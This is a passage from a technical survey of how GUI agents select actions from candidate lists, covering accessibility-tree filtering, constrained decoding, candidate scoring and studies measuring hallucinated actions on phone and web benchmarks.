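For icons, LELANTE tries to fill this gap with an image classifier that adds a text label to the screen description, since LELANTE's main model takes only text as input. This works best for icons with a widely shared meaning, but the label could mislead the model when an app uses a familiar icon for an unusual purpose.

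Labels may also exist without being linked to the right element. Vardanyan describes websites that put a field's help text at the end of the page's code, although it appears next to the field on the screen. A program that relies on the order of the tree would separate the two. It could use their positions on the screen instead, but text near a field does not always belong to it.

Custom-drawn areas cause a more serious problem. Google Sheets and the design programs Figma and Canva draw much of their interface on a canvas, an area that the web page fills with pixels. The accessibility tree may contain the canvas but not the controls drawn on it, and filtering cannot recover controls that are missing from the tree. Zhang lets the larger model add a few taps or drags at positions it reads from the screenshot, and each then becomes an ordinary candidate.

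The tree can also be wrong about what an element does. If an app fails to mark a working button as clickable, a filter like ADWISE's will remove it. An app may also mark an element as clickable when it doesn't respond. Liu and colleagues list a related app fault, where a surrounding or neighbouring element intercepts a touch intended for the target. A program that only reads the tree would still list the target.

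A permissive filter ignores these markings and offers every operation on every visible element. This can recover buttons that an app has marked incorrectly, but it also fills the list with actions that do nothing, leaving the model to work out which elements are usable. Whether a strict or permissive filter is better depends on how reliable the app's markings are.

Duplicate names are easier to handle. In *HobbyLM*, Ganesan, Hariharan and Prabhurajhan (2026) built a small Windows agent that identifies its targets by name and type, such as the button "Edit". If a window contains several "Edit" buttons, their name and type don't distinguish them. Separate IDs let the program tell the buttons apart, but the model still has to match each button to its item. A description such as "Edit, next to Hotel" lets it do that.

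It's unclear how often these problems occur, because Vardanyan's account only gives examples of missing labels and misplaced text from practical experience with one agent. The examples show that the problems exist on major websites, but a developer would need to test the particular apps an agent will use.

### Shortening long lists

Even an accurate list can be too long for the model. Ganesan and colleagues' agent uses a 500-million-parameter model that can process 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) at once. When they described screens with 100 elements, 58% of the descriptions exceeded this limit, so they included at most 45 elements and put interactive controls first. They used the same rule during training, so the model learned from the kind of list it would later receive.

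On a screen with 100 elements, this removes at least 55. Many of those may be plain text, but if the screen has more than 45 working controls, the rule must remove some of them too. Larger models can have the same problem if the list is cut without regard to which candidates are useful. In Zhang's experiment with unfiltered lists, the program listed candidates in tree order and kept only the first 253. Each node had six candidates, so about 42 nodes filled the list.

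Vardanyan uses a separate, cheaper model to read the whole tree and the user's request and select the relevant parts. This model is instructed to keep all navigation, forms and buttons, and to shorten repetitive content to the first five items. On a page with 50 similar products, for example, the main model might receive the first five and the controls for moving to the next page.

This reduced the main model's input from about 10,000 tokens per step to between 500 and 1,000 on one long task. Total cost fell by 57%, even though the agent made 34% more tool calls, partly to request content that the cheaper model had removed. These savings were measured in a single comparison and depend on page size.

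Shortening the list this way can also hide the right control, because the cheaper model has to predict what the agent will need and can be wrong. Vardanyan reduces this risk by marking each gap, for example with "[refs 1001-5000 trimmed]", and letting the main model request the missing range. Without such a marker, a shortened list looks the same as a complete one, so the main model might act as if a trimmed control does not exist.

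### Numbered marks from a screenshot

If the tree is missing or poor, a program can detect controls in the screenshot instead. Liu and colleagues trained an image model to find buttons, text fields and other elements on app screens. Their program draws a numbered box around each element that looks interactive and sends the marked screenshot to a language model. The language model returns an operation and a number, and the program uses that box to find the right position.

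The result is a set-of-marks like the numbered screenshot in Rawles and colleagues' phone agent, but the boxes come from an image model, so they can cover visible controls that are missing from the tree.

To test the image model, Liu and colleagues compared its boxes with boxes drawn by people. They measured the overlap of two boxes, X and Y, as

IoU = area(X ∩ Y) / area(X ∪ Y)

A detection counted as correct if the area shared by the predicted and actual boxes was at least half of the total area they covered. By this standard, the model found about 80% of icon buttons and 72% of text buttons, but only 51% of text fields.

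Fewer text fields would be missing from the list than the low figure suggests, because the image model's main problem was confusing text fields with buttons. A text field that it mistakes for a button still receives a number, so the language model can select it. In a separate test with 100 screen changes, GPT-4o produced the right result in 90 cases on the first attempt and in 99 after a second. In the remaining case, the image model had missed the necessary control, so the control had no number.

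These were short tasks with a description of the required action, such as "expand menu". The results show that the language model could usually match the description to the right number, but not that it could plan a longer task. The image model also cannot read the app's internal information, so it may number a disabled button or be unable to tell whether an element accepts text. Liu and colleagues suggest checking the app's code for these details when the code is available.

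Numbered marks become harder to use when a page has many small controls. Vardanyan describes a calendar whose days are only 24 pixels wide, so the numbers overlap and cover the dates the model needs to read. Liu and colleagues saw no clear drop in success on screens with more controls, but their highest category started at 40 controls, while Vardanyan describes pages with hundreds.

Vardanyan therefore uses the accessibility tree by default and takes a screenshot only when controls are missing from the tree. A separate vision model then locates the missing controls and returns them as text, for example with the label "14 November" and an ID. The main model can select them like elements from the tree, without reading a crowded image. But the vision model still has to find the right positions, and Vardanyan reports that current models do this unreliably on dense grids of small elements.

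## Holding the model to the list

A developer can tell the model to stay within the candidate list, have the program check each answer, block disallowed text while the model is writing, or have the model score the candidates instead of writing an action. Each method is stricter than the one before it, and the last two need more control over the model.

### An instruction in the prompt

The simplest method is to state the restriction in the prompt. In *MobiBench* (2025), a benchmark for phone agents, the prompt lists the elements on the current screen and includes a rule that the model must choose an element ID from that list. The rule adds only a few words and works with any model, including those available only through a hosted service.

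Instructing the model to choose only from the list does not guarantee that it will. In the study by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 32.6% of actions were outside the list despite such an instruction. The program therefore has to handle cases where the model outputs "click 17" and the list ends at 12. Otherwise, it may crash, ignore the action or, if it keeps records from earlier screens, tap whatever used to be number 17.

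### Checking the answer and asking again

A program can avoid this by checking that the ID is on the list before it acts. If it isn't, the program discards the answer and asks the model again. Like the instruction, this check works with any model.

*Make LLM a Testing Expert* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, GPTDroid, which tests Android apps by asking ChatGPT what to do on each screen. The model replies with an operation and the name of an element, such as a click on "ADD INCOME". If GPTDroid cannot match the name to anything on the page, it prompts the model to choose again, stating that the page has no such element and listing the elements again.

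The web agents in *LoWAgent* can retry only at the next step, so an invalid answer presumably uses up one of the 30 or 40 actions allowed for the task. Asking again immediately saves that action but requires another call to the model.

The number of attempts needed depends on how often the model's answers are valid. Suppose each answer is valid with probability v, and each attempt is an independent sample from the same prompt. The program then needs 1/v attempts on average, and k attempts all fail with probability

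(1 − v)^k

If a third of the answers are invalid and attempts are independent, three attempts all fail in about 4% of cases. Real attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, because a model that has wrongly named a search box may well name it again. Some agents always take the model's most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same invalid answer each time. The program then has to change the prompt, as GPTDroid does with its error message.

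The program also needs a rule for when the retries run out. *Improving Random Testing via LLM-powered UI Tarpit Escaping for Mobile Apps* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that taps at random to find crashes and calls GPT-4o when the taps stop reaching new screens. After eight nearly identical screens in a row, the program asks the model which of the listed actions would lead to a different screen, and executes the one it chooses. If the app is still stuck, the program adds the failed attempt to the prompt and asks again, up to ten times by default. After that, the program presses "back" itself.

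These retries start when the screen stays the same, whether or not the ID was valid, so they also cover listed actions that have no effect. Xu and colleagues checked 582 such situations by hand and found that the model's choices had resolved 424 of them, or 73%. Of the 158 failures, 102 occurred because the accessibility data lacked information, which the model could not recover by answering again.

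A fixed fallback such as "back" always gives the program a listed action to execute, but that action can still do harm. Random testing got stuck, for example, on a page in the podcast app AntennaPod where pressing "back" cancels the user's selection. A testing tool that does this only misses a chance to find a crash, but an agent that presses "back" on an expense form could discard everything it has entered. An agent working for a user would often do better to stop and report that it has no valid answer.

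Some programs repair an invalid answer instead of rejecting it. *Rehearsed Multi-Agent Live Product Demonstrations with Real-Time Voice Question Answering* (2026) describes a system that writes scripts for software demonstrations. The model receives a list of elements the system found earlier, and the system checks every target in the script against that list. It replaces any unlisted target with a search for matching text on the page and flags it for the rehearsal. This is reasonable when a rehearsal follows, but without one the search could find the wrong control or none at all.

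### Blocking tokens during generation

Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing an invalid answer. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and other software picks one. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities before the software picks.

For this, the program needs a grammar, a set of rules that describes every allowed output. The grammar for the expense form in the previous section could be a single rule:

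answer → a0 | a1 | a2 | … | a9

Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, describe the general algorithm. Applied to a candidate list, it works like this:

1. The program builds the grammar from the current list.
2. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
3. A checker tests whether the text so far, plus each token, could still become an allowed output.
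4. The program sets the probability of every token that fails the test to zero, and rescales the others so that they add up to one.
5. It picks a token from the rescaled probabilities and adds it to the text.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until the output is complete.

The third step requires looking ahead. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total. After "1+2", the checker blocks another "+", because the sum would then contain the even number 2. But it allows another "2", because the text could still become "1+221". On the expense form, the checker would allow "a" and then a single digit, so the model could not write "a17".

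This guarantees that every finished output is on the list. If the model reaches its length limit partway through an output, for example in a long text entry, the program has to discard the unfinished output.

Maninger and colleagues tested constrained decoding on a related task, writing code that calls web services such as Slack and Google Calendar. They compared it with adding documentation to the prompt, which resembles showing the model a list without enforcing it. The documentation reduced the number of invented addresses and arguments, and constrained decoding eliminated them. On 395 synthetic tasks, constrained decoding also increased the average share of correct calls by 209% when the model had to write the whole call, and by 143% when the prompt already contained the address. When the address was given, documentation alone lowered the share by 3% because it led models to add unnecessary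 parameters.

These increases are relative to a low starting point, since the models got most calls wrong without help. Web services also publish exact specifications, whereas a GUI agent's list comes from an accessibility tree that may have errors. The experiment shows that enforcement can improve correctness as well as validity, but the size of the effect may be different for GUI agents.

The main practical requirement is access to the model's token probabilities. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) reported that the method could not be used with hosted services such as OpenAI's because they did not provide these probabilities. Providers have since begun to apply constraints themselves. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) gives OpenAI as an example. A developer who uses such a service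 can enforce only the kinds of constraint it supports.

Rebuilding the grammar for each screen also takes time. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes earlier methods as impractical for grammars that change often, because they need lengthy preparation. Li and colleagues had this problem when generating program code, where the rules changed after every segment. They sampled a token, checked it, and tried another only if it failed. This was more than three times as fast as two methods that worked out the allowed tokens in advance. A GUI agent's grammar changes only once per step and may contain just a few dozen IDs, so rebuilding it should be quick.

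The grammar also has to restrict both the operation and the target element. *T2T Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that turns video tutorials into training examples for GUI agents. Its constraint allows only operations that exist on the platform in the video, so the model cannot output a phone swipe for a web page. But the model describes the target element in free text, so it can still describe one that isn't there. Similarly, a fixed grammar that accepts "click" followed by any number would allow "click 99" on a screen with ten elements. To prevent this, the program has to take the permitted numbers from the current list.

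### How masking can change the choice

Blocking tokens in this way, known as masking, can also change which of the valid actions the model chooses. Let C be the candidate list and p(y) the probability that the unrestricted model would write the complete output y. Ideally, the program would discard every output outside C and keep the model's preferences among the rest. The probability of a listed output y would then be

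p(y) / Σ p(y′), summed over all y′ in C

This is the target distribution. Masking works on one token at a time instead. If x is the text so far and V(x) is the set of tokens that the checker allows next, the probability of an allowed token t becomes

q(t | x) = p(t | x) / Σ p(u | x), summed over all u in V(x)

The checker tests only whether a token can lead to a valid output, not how likely the model would be to write that output.

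Suppose an agent has to copy the label of a link, and the page's links are "Shop used cars" and "Menu archive". The model's most likely plan is to open a menu, but the page has no menu button.

| First token | Probability of the token | Probability that the model then finishes a valid label | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| menu | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| shop | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The remaining 0.3 goes to tokens that cannot begin either label. In the target distribution, "menu" has a probability of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.18), or about 5%. With masking, its probability is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or about 71%.

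Once the program has picked "menu", the checker allows only the rest of "Menu archive", which the model would hardly ever have written on its own. The agent therefore opens the archive in 71% of cases, although the model would be much more likely to choose the shop if it chose between the two complete labels. Masking has turned a hallucinated action into a valid but wrong one. This could easily happen with GUI agents, because the controls they invent often have common names such as "Search" or "Find", and real labels can begin with the same words.

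Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give the example of a model that assigns equal probability to every string of five binary digits. The output must be five digits long, and if the first is 0, the rest must be 0 too. That leaves 17 valid strings: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. The model should write 00000 one time in 17, but with masking it does so half the time, because it picks the first digit before the restriction on the others takes effect.

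To correct this, the program would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model goes on to finish a valid output, as in the last column of the table. No known method calculates that chance efficiently in general. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that exact conditioning is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle, even for a rule as simple as a fixed output length.

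Özgü and colleagues estimate it instead, using 1,000 unrestricted outputs for each grammar to train a small model that predicts which beginnings lead to valid endings. On average, this brought the output four to five times closer to the target distribution than masking did, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. It took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while an older method that repeatedly samples and corrects itself took up to 20 times as long.

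This approach suits a grammar that stays the same for many requests. A GUI agent would need a new set of outputs for each new list, which would take far more computation than the decision itself. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model with the mask on, rewarding it for the quality of its complete outputs. This training could suit changing lists better if it carries over to new screens.

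Checking and retrying avoids this problem. If the program samples repeatedly from the same prompt and keeps the first valid answer, it draws exactly from the target distribution. In the example with the two links, only 19% of the answers would be valid, so the program would need about five attempts on average.

If the list is short, the program can also calculate the target distribution directly by computing the model's probability for each complete label and dividing it by the sum of all the labels' probabilities. However, longer labels tend to have lower probabilities because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so a good action with a long label may rank below a worse one with a short label.

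### Identifiers of a single token

A simpler solution is to give each candidate a single-token ID and stop generation after that token. Every allowed token is then a complete, valid output, so masking gives the same probabilities as the target distribution. For example, if the model assigns a probability of 0.3 to B, 0.1 to D, and none to the other listed letters, both methods choose B 75% of the time.

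Some models split an ID such as "12" into two tokens, "1" and "2". On a screen with 12 elements, such a model might start to write "17". The checker allows the "1" but blocks the "7", so the agent ends up with element 1, 10, 11 or 12. Developers can avoid this by using letters or other symbols that they have confirmed are single tokens as IDs. The program can add any fixed text the answer needs around the ID, such as brackets.

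Single-token IDs preserve the model's preferences among the listed actions, but those preferences may be weak. If the model puts 99% of its probability on IDs outside the list, masking rescales the remaining 1% to 100%, which can make a slight preference look like a confident choice. A program with access to the original probabilities could record how much probability masking removed and treat a large amount as a warning.

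If an agent explains its reasoning before it acts, the program can leave the explanation unrestricted and apply the mask only to the ID. But if the explanation ends with a plan to use a search box that isn't there, no ID will fit the plan unless the list includes a candidate such as "none of these".

### Scoring every candidate

The program can also have the model score each candidate, then execute the one with the highest score. Because the model doesn't write an action, the program has nothing to parse or correct.

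This idea is older than GUI agents based on language models. Some text adventure games for AI research supply the commands that the game will accept at that moment, called admissible commands, and researchers trained agents to score them. In 2022, Huang and colleagues had a language model write plans for household tasks in ordinary words, then replaced each step with the most similar available action. SayCan, a robot system from the same year, scored each of the robot's skills by multiplying the language model's estimate that the skill would be a useful next step by a learned estimate that it would succeed in the current situation. A candidate list in effect sets the estimate of success to 1 for actions on the list and 0 for all others.

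*V-Droid* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses scoring to choose actions on phones. The program prompts the model separately for each candidate action, giving it the task, the history and the screen, and asking whether the action would help. The model must answer "Yes" or "No". A small additional layer turns the probabilities for the first token of the answer into a score, and the program executes the action with the highest score.

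Phone screens have only about 20 interactive elements on average, which limits the time needed to ask about every candidate. The prompts are identical except for the final question, so the model can process the shared part once and answer the questions in parallel. Dai and colleagues turn off the on-screen keyboard to avoid adding a candidate for every key.

The model needs training before its scores are useful. With the ordinary version of Llama-3.1-8B, the agent completed none of the tasks in AndroidWorld, and with GPT-4 it completed 34.5%. Dai and colleagues therefore trained Llama on about 110,000 pairs, each containing the right action and a wrong one for the same screen. For scores s⁺ (right) and s⁻ (wrong), the training minimises

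−log σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. This penalty is 0.69 if both actions have the same score, and falls to 0.13 if the right one is two points ahead. The model therefore learns to tell apart the actions it has to choose between. After this training, the agent completed 59.5% of the tasks.

Some training examples began on a wrong screen, where the right action was usually to go back. These made up only about 2.5% of the data, because with too many of them the model kept choosing "back".

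V-Droid still generates text in two places. If the chosen action is to type, open an app or answer the user, a language model has to supply the content, which applied to 12.4% of actions in 2,000 real phone tasks. The agent also writes a summary of each step for its memory. Writing the summary took 3.03 of the 4.3 seconds in an average step, while choosing an action by scoring took only 0.44 seconds and adding content took 0.30.

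*Lightweight Neural App Control* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2024) presents LiMAC, a system that uses a much smaller model, with about 520 million parameters. LiMAC represents each element on the screen as a vector based on the element's text, image and properties. The model first chooses one of eleven types of action, such as clicking or scrolling. If it chooses a click, it produces another vector and selects the element whose vector is most similar. Comparing vectors works for any number of elements, whereas an ordinary classifier needs a fixed set of options.

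LiMAC uses a separate model to write text and app names, which fewer than 15% of actions need. The program makes that model begin its answer with the action type LiMAC has already chosen, so the model can only fill in the rest.

LiMAC always chooses an element that is on the screen, but that element may not respond to a click. The model receives "clickable" as one of an element's properties and has to learn what that property means.

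*GUI-JEPA* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) removes text generation altogether. The system has about 500 million parameters and uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of network that learns by predicting a description of the hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. It converts the screenshot into vectors once, then adapts them for each candidate using the action type and the relevant part of the screen. It scores each candidate by how well the result matches the instruction. A small text model adds a second score based on the element's label, and the program picks the candidate with the highest total.

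For text entry, GUI-JEPA copies a passage from the user's goal, such as a book title. It therefore cannot write a message of its own or use a value seen in another app. Copying is also difficult, and when the system had only the overall goal to work from, it got the text entry right in 52.5% of cases.

Wang and colleagues compared GUI-JEPA with a Qwen2.5-VL-7B model they trained to write its actions as text. Both received the same screens and candidates from AndroidControl, a collection of recorded phone tasks.

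| | GUI-JEPA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions, given an instruction for each step | 84.1% | 91.0% |
| Correct actions, given only the overall goal | 61.0% | 70.9% |
| Typical time per decision | 52–74 ms | 207 ms |

GUI-JEPA was faster but less accurate, even though it trained on more than three times as many recordings. Its speed comes partly from its smaller size, since writing the action took only about half of the larger model's time. The times leave out capturing the screen and reading the accessibility tree, which both systems must do.

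The comparison covers single steps, and each system received the correct history at each step, so one mistake could not lead to another. GUI-JEPA has no "finish" action yet, so it could not complete a whole task on its own.

A program that picks the highest-scoring candidate will choose something even if every candidate is bad. But it can also use the scores to detect uncertain choices. With GUI-JEPA, errors were more likely when the gap between the two highest scores was small. When one correct and one incorrect decision were picked at random, the gap was larger for the correct one 74% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest passing uncertain steps to a larger model.

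### What the guarantee covers

Masking, scoring, and checking the model's output with a listed action as the fallback all guarantee that the program executes an action from the candidate list, but an instruction in the prompt does not. Whether that action will work depends on how the program built the list. For example, GUI-JEPA's program adds a tap for every element it lists, including those the app marks only as scrollable, so the system can select a listed tap that does nothing.

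The list may also lack the right action. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 1.6–2.6% of the recorded clicks had no matching candidate, so no method of choosing from the list could have reproduced them. The list can also become outdated, because it reflects the screen as it was when the program read it. If a pop-up appears while the model is selecting an action, the chosen ID is still on the list, but the tap may land on the pop-up.

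Even a complete and current list can consist mostly of unhelpful actions. The AntennaPod page where random testing got stuck had 33 usable elements, which gave 70 possible actions. Only "back" and the button for subscribing to the podcast left the page, and only the subscribe button led to anything new. An agent that picked from those 70 actions at random would never make an invalid choice, but it would stay on the same page 97% of the time.

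## How much selection reduces hallucinated actions, and which errors remain

The 2026 study by Aghzal, Stein and Yao found a very large drop in hallucinated actions when an agent chose from a list of executable elements, but it does not show whether the agent completed more tasks as a result. It is the closest thing to a full test, which would run the same agent with and without the list and count both hallucinated actions and completed tasks.

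### Three ways of giving an action

Aghzal, Stein and Yao used the 104 test tasks of Mind2Web-Live, a benchmark on live websites. Experts had already marked the intermediate states each task must pass through, and the researchers turned these into short plans. For a task about deals at an amusement park, the plan was to open the park's page and go to its ticket store. This let them study how well a model carries out a good plan, separately from how well it plans. Their main model, gpt-5-nano, read a text description of each page instead of screenshots.

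They compared three settings:

| Setting | Available operations | What the model wrote | Hallucinated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole action | Click, type, select, hover | The operation and its target | 34.0% |
| Action ID | Click, type, select, hover | The identifier of one listed action | 2.0% |
| Broader set | Also Google search, opening any web address, going back and giving an answer | The operation, with an element number or text | 3.0% |

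With the same four operations, returning an identifier reduced hallucinated actions by a factor of 17. Errors accumulate over a task, and the runs that followed the experts' plans took about seven actions on average. If errors were independent, all seven actions would be valid 5% of the time at the higher error rate and 87% of the time at the lower one. An agent can often recover from an invalid action, so these figures don't predict how often tasks succeed.

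The rates come from one small model, and the paper doesn't report how many actions each rate is based on. A difference of 32 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 2.0% and 3.0% could easily be.

### What the model saw

The drop in hallucinated actions could come from showing the model a list of available actions, or from letting it answer with a short identifier. A prompt in the paper's appendix supports the second explanation. It asks for a whole action, but it already includes the list and tells the model not to output anything else. If the researchers used this prompt in the whole-action setting, a third of the model's actions were not on the list it had been given. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues later got almost the same rate from a different model with nearly the same prompt.

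The model may not have seen a list when it wrote whole actions. The printed prompt also asks for the action's index, and the appendix contains no prompt that asks for an identifier alone, so the printed prompt might belong to the action-ID setting. If the model saw a list only in that setting, the list itself would account for part of the improvement.

The prompt for the broader set shows the model an accessibility tree with a number in front of each element, and the model gives that number when it clicks an element or fills in a field. This means that hallucinated actions were rare in both settings where the model could refer to elements by number, which gives the identifier explanation some support. The web agent in *WebChallenger* (2026) also has the model return an index from a numbered list, because this proved more reliable than tool calls for small open-weight models.

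Aghzal, Stein and Yao do not explain the 2.0% that remained. They count an action as valid if its target exists on the page, and they describe no mechanism that blocks invalid actions. The model could have returned an identifier that was not on the list, or the live page could have changed after the program built the list.

### Invented addresses

The 3.0% rate for the broader set overstates the model's reliability because the set includes Google searches and "goto" actions. A search accepts any query and "goto" accepts any web address, so neither can name a missing element, and both increase the total number of actions without adding hallucinated ones. The prompt required one of these two actions at the first step of every run. If they made up half of all actions, for example, the rate among the remaining actions would be 6.0%.

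The model invented web addresses instead of buttons, and 32.0% of its "goto" actions led to links that did not exist. If a fifth of all actions were "goto", these errors would add 6.4 percentage points, raising the 3.0% to 9.4%.

The 32.0% figure is approximate. A link counted as existing if gpt-5-nano classified its page as displaying any information. This test could miss real pages that loaded slowly and accept error pages that contained some text.

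A program can offer web addresses as candidates for the model to select. *WebChallenger* lists bookmarks and the addresses the agent has already visited, so the model can return to a known page without writing its address. It also keeps an action for typing a new address, so the model can still invent one.

### When nothing on the list fits

With the broader set, the model often searched Google or went directly to a web address when it was unsure. When it had to return an identifier, it made the arbitrary choices mentioned earlier.

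This is unsurprising because the list in the action-ID setting contained only clicks, typing, selections and hovers. The model had to operate some element at every step and could not go back or answer that nothing on the page would help.

The paper does not count the arbitrary choices, but an invented example shows why they matter. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, each requiring one click on a link called "Shop". In 34 of them, the model plans to use a search box that the page does not have. When it has to return an identifier, it picks a link other than "Shop", such as "Careers", in 32 of these tasks and returns an unlisted number in the other two.

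| Outcome | Model writes the whole action | Model returns an identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks "Shop" | 60 | 60 |
| Clicks another link | 6 | 38 |
| Hallucinated action | 34 | 2 |

Hallucinated actions fall by 94%, and the agent still completes 60 tasks. Every error that selection removed has become a valid but wrong action.

The result would be better if some of the 32 redirected choices landed on "Shop". If ρ is the share that do, the agent completes

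60 + 32ρ

tasks. A random pick from 20 links gives ρ = 0.05, which adds fewer than two tasks. A model that notices there is no search box and reconsiders might reach ρ = 0.5, which adds 16. So the value of selection depends heavily on what the model does when its first plan is impossible, and Aghzal, Stein and Yao did not measure that. In the later experiment that removed the model's chosen action from the list, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues checked whether the replacement was listed, not whether it served the task.

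Selection could even make outcomes worse if the model clicks the wrong link instead of attempting an action that doesn't exist. When a program rejects a hallucinated action, such as typing in a nonexistent search box, the page stays the same and the model can use the error message to correct itself. A click on the wrong link produces no error message and takes the agent to another page. The agent then has to notice the mistake before it can go back. On some pages, the wrong click also has consequences, such as cancelling an order.

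### Failures that selection leaves

Aghzal, Stein and Yao report task success only for the broader set, where gpt-5-nano completed 36.4% of tasks with the experts' plans. Because they give no success rate for the whole-action or action-ID settings, their comparison supports the claim that selection makes actions executable much more often, but does not directly measure whether it makes them correct.

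The figures for the broader set show that most failures had a cause other than hallucinated actions. The model took seven actions per task and 3.0% of them were hallucinated. That is about 21 hallucinated actions per 100 tasks, so at most 21 of those tasks contained one. About 64 in 100 tasks failed. If all these numbers describe the same runs, at least 42 in 100 tasks failed without a hallucinated action, which is two-thirds of the failures. Some of these failures could come from invented addresses, which the 3.0% does not include.

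The paper reports several other failure rates. They have different denominators, so they can't be added together.

| Measure | Percentage of | gpt-5-nano | claude-haiku-4.5 | gemini-flash-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid action that changed nothing | All actions | 34.2% | 23.6% or 25.6% | 41.2% |
| Same action more than three times | Failures | 10.4% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Link that did not exist | "Goto" actions | 32.0% | 25.3% | 31.2% |
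| Page outside the required website | All actions (page states for claude-haiku-4.5) | 16.7% | 16.9% | 14.7% |
| Task completed with the experts' plan | All tasks | 36.4% | 29.2% | 17.3% |

The paper prints both figures for claude-haiku-4.5's redundant actions without explaining the difference.

With the broader action set, a third of gpt-5-nano's actions changed nothing, more than eleven times as many as were hallucinated. Not all the actions that changed nothing were mistakes, since the set includes one action that saves information for later and another that gives the final answer, and neither should change the page. But the researchers take the high share as a sign that the model understood little about what its actions would do.

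Repetition looks like a smaller problem partly because of how the paper counts it. If "failures" means failed tasks, gpt-5-nano's 10.4% is about 7% of all tasks. The threshold of more than three identical actions also misses some loops. In the amusement park task, the agent had to choose "Great Escape Park" from a menu on the Six Flags website. It tried three times, clicking the menu before each retry, and every selection failed. The prompt forbids repeating the previous action, but alternating between two actions does not break that rule, and three attempts are too few to count as repetition.

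The agent also took a valid but wrong action in that run. Before it reached the menu, it clicked a search result about deals at Great Adventure, a different Six Flags park. In another task, it had to filter job listings by the "Safety" department but instead clicked a button labelled "Safety" that led to a page about the company's safety practices. Both targets existed and worked, so an accurate candidate list would have included them.

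The success rates for all three models also depend on gpt-5-nano's judgement of whether the agent had completed the task. The researchers checked 50 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 43.

### Asking for a new plan

Aghzal, Stein and Yao tested replanning after a failure. A separate check decided whether the agent had completed each step of its plan, and if the agent kept failing, the model could revise the plan once. They also proposed letting agents signal uncertainty or ask for a new plan, but did not test this.

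Revising the plan once substantially improved both the share of completed steps and overall task success, although gemini-flash-2.5 gained little. The new plans were less like the experts' plans than the old ones were. For plans written in ordinary language, the share of the experts' steps that the plans matched exactly fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. The researchers suggest that the new plans were easier to carry out because the agent had learned from exploring the site. This is good evidence that replanning helps, but the check triggered the replanning, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can tell when it needs a new plan.

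Zhang's *ScopeAct* has a signal, BREAK, which the smaller model outputs to get help from the larger one. On AndroidWorld, Zhang measured a success rate of 96.3% under a generous limit on time and actions. V-Droid, which also chooses from a list but has no such signal, completed 52.0% of tasks. But *ScopeAct* also uses far more recent models, has the larger one plan the task and review the result, and adds text and coordinates to the list, so it is unknown how much of the 44-point gap comes from BREAK.

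*ScopeAct* also calls the larger model automatically when screens repeat, when progress stops, or after 12 actions on the same part of the plan, so it does not rely on the smaller model to notice every problem. This seems sensible, because a model that keeps trying an unresponsive menu may also fail to report that it is stuck. The larger model handled an average of 5.3 calls per task. If a typical task needs one call for the plan and one for the final review, about three were left for rescues and further reviews.

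A model that can signal for help may also do so when a useful action is on the list. The agent then makes an unnecessary call and may abandon a good plan. A fair test would run the same agent with and without the signal, and count unnecessary requests as well as completed tasks.

### Restricting actions outside the model

The web agent in *LASER* (2023) already had a set of permitted actions for each type of page, because its language model usually, but not always, chose valid actions.

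*Guardian* (Ran, Wang and colleagues, 2024) moves this control into a separate program for testing Android apps. The program decides which actions the model can plan with. If new information shows that an earlier plan was wrong, the program removes the actions that no longer make sense, restores the app to its state before those actions, and asks the model to plan again. *ARIA* (2026), a paper on testing car infotainment software, summarises the method as moving state management and logical constraints out of the model, with one checked action per round.

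With ChatGPT as the model, Guardian completed 28 of 58 tasks (48.3%) in 23 popular apps. Ran and colleagues report a 154% relative improvement over earlier methods, which corresponds to 11 completed tasks for the comparison method. Guardian also went back and replanned, so the improvement reflects the combined effect of replanning and restricting actions.

The result has not carried over to every benchmark. In a later comparison by the developers of VisiDroid, another testing tool, Guardian had a completion rate of only 1.3%. *DragonCrawl* (Puligadda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that checks Uber's apps after each code change, quotes this figure as context. The tasks were different, and the cause of the failures cannot be determined from the completion rate alone, but the result shows that a restricted set of actions does not guarantee that an agent will complete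 its tasks.

Few studies count invalid actions both with and without a list, and no published study appears to do so for a single phone agent. The DragonCrawl study comes closest. Its prompt gives GPT-4o a list of available actions and requires it to refer to elements by their identifiers. The program checks each answer and prompts GPT-4o again if the element does not exist.

Puligadda and colleagues removed the prompt's constraints and left the rest of the system unchanged. They ran each of 1,013 test flows, such as booking a trip, five times with each version. Without the constraints, the success rate fell from 95.9% to 89.6%, and the average run grew from 15.1 to 16.4 actions and from 4.8 to 5.7 minutes.

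This is better evidence about task success than the web comparison, because a run counted as a success only if the app reached the right final state and passed every check on the way. But the constraints also covered the answer format and other rules for the agent's behaviour. Without the constraints, the agent "more often emitted invalid actions" or strayed from the intended path, and the researchers did not count these errors separately. The list may therefore account for only part of the 6.3-point difference.

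With the constraints in place, the model's first choice was the correct next action in 92.1% of decisions overall, but in only 87.4% of decisions in complex flows with branches and repeated steps. Some of the choices counted as wrong may have been reasonable alternatives, since the team sometimes finds in its regular reviews that the model has taken a better path than the recorded one.

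## Web pages: element numbers compared with screen coordinates

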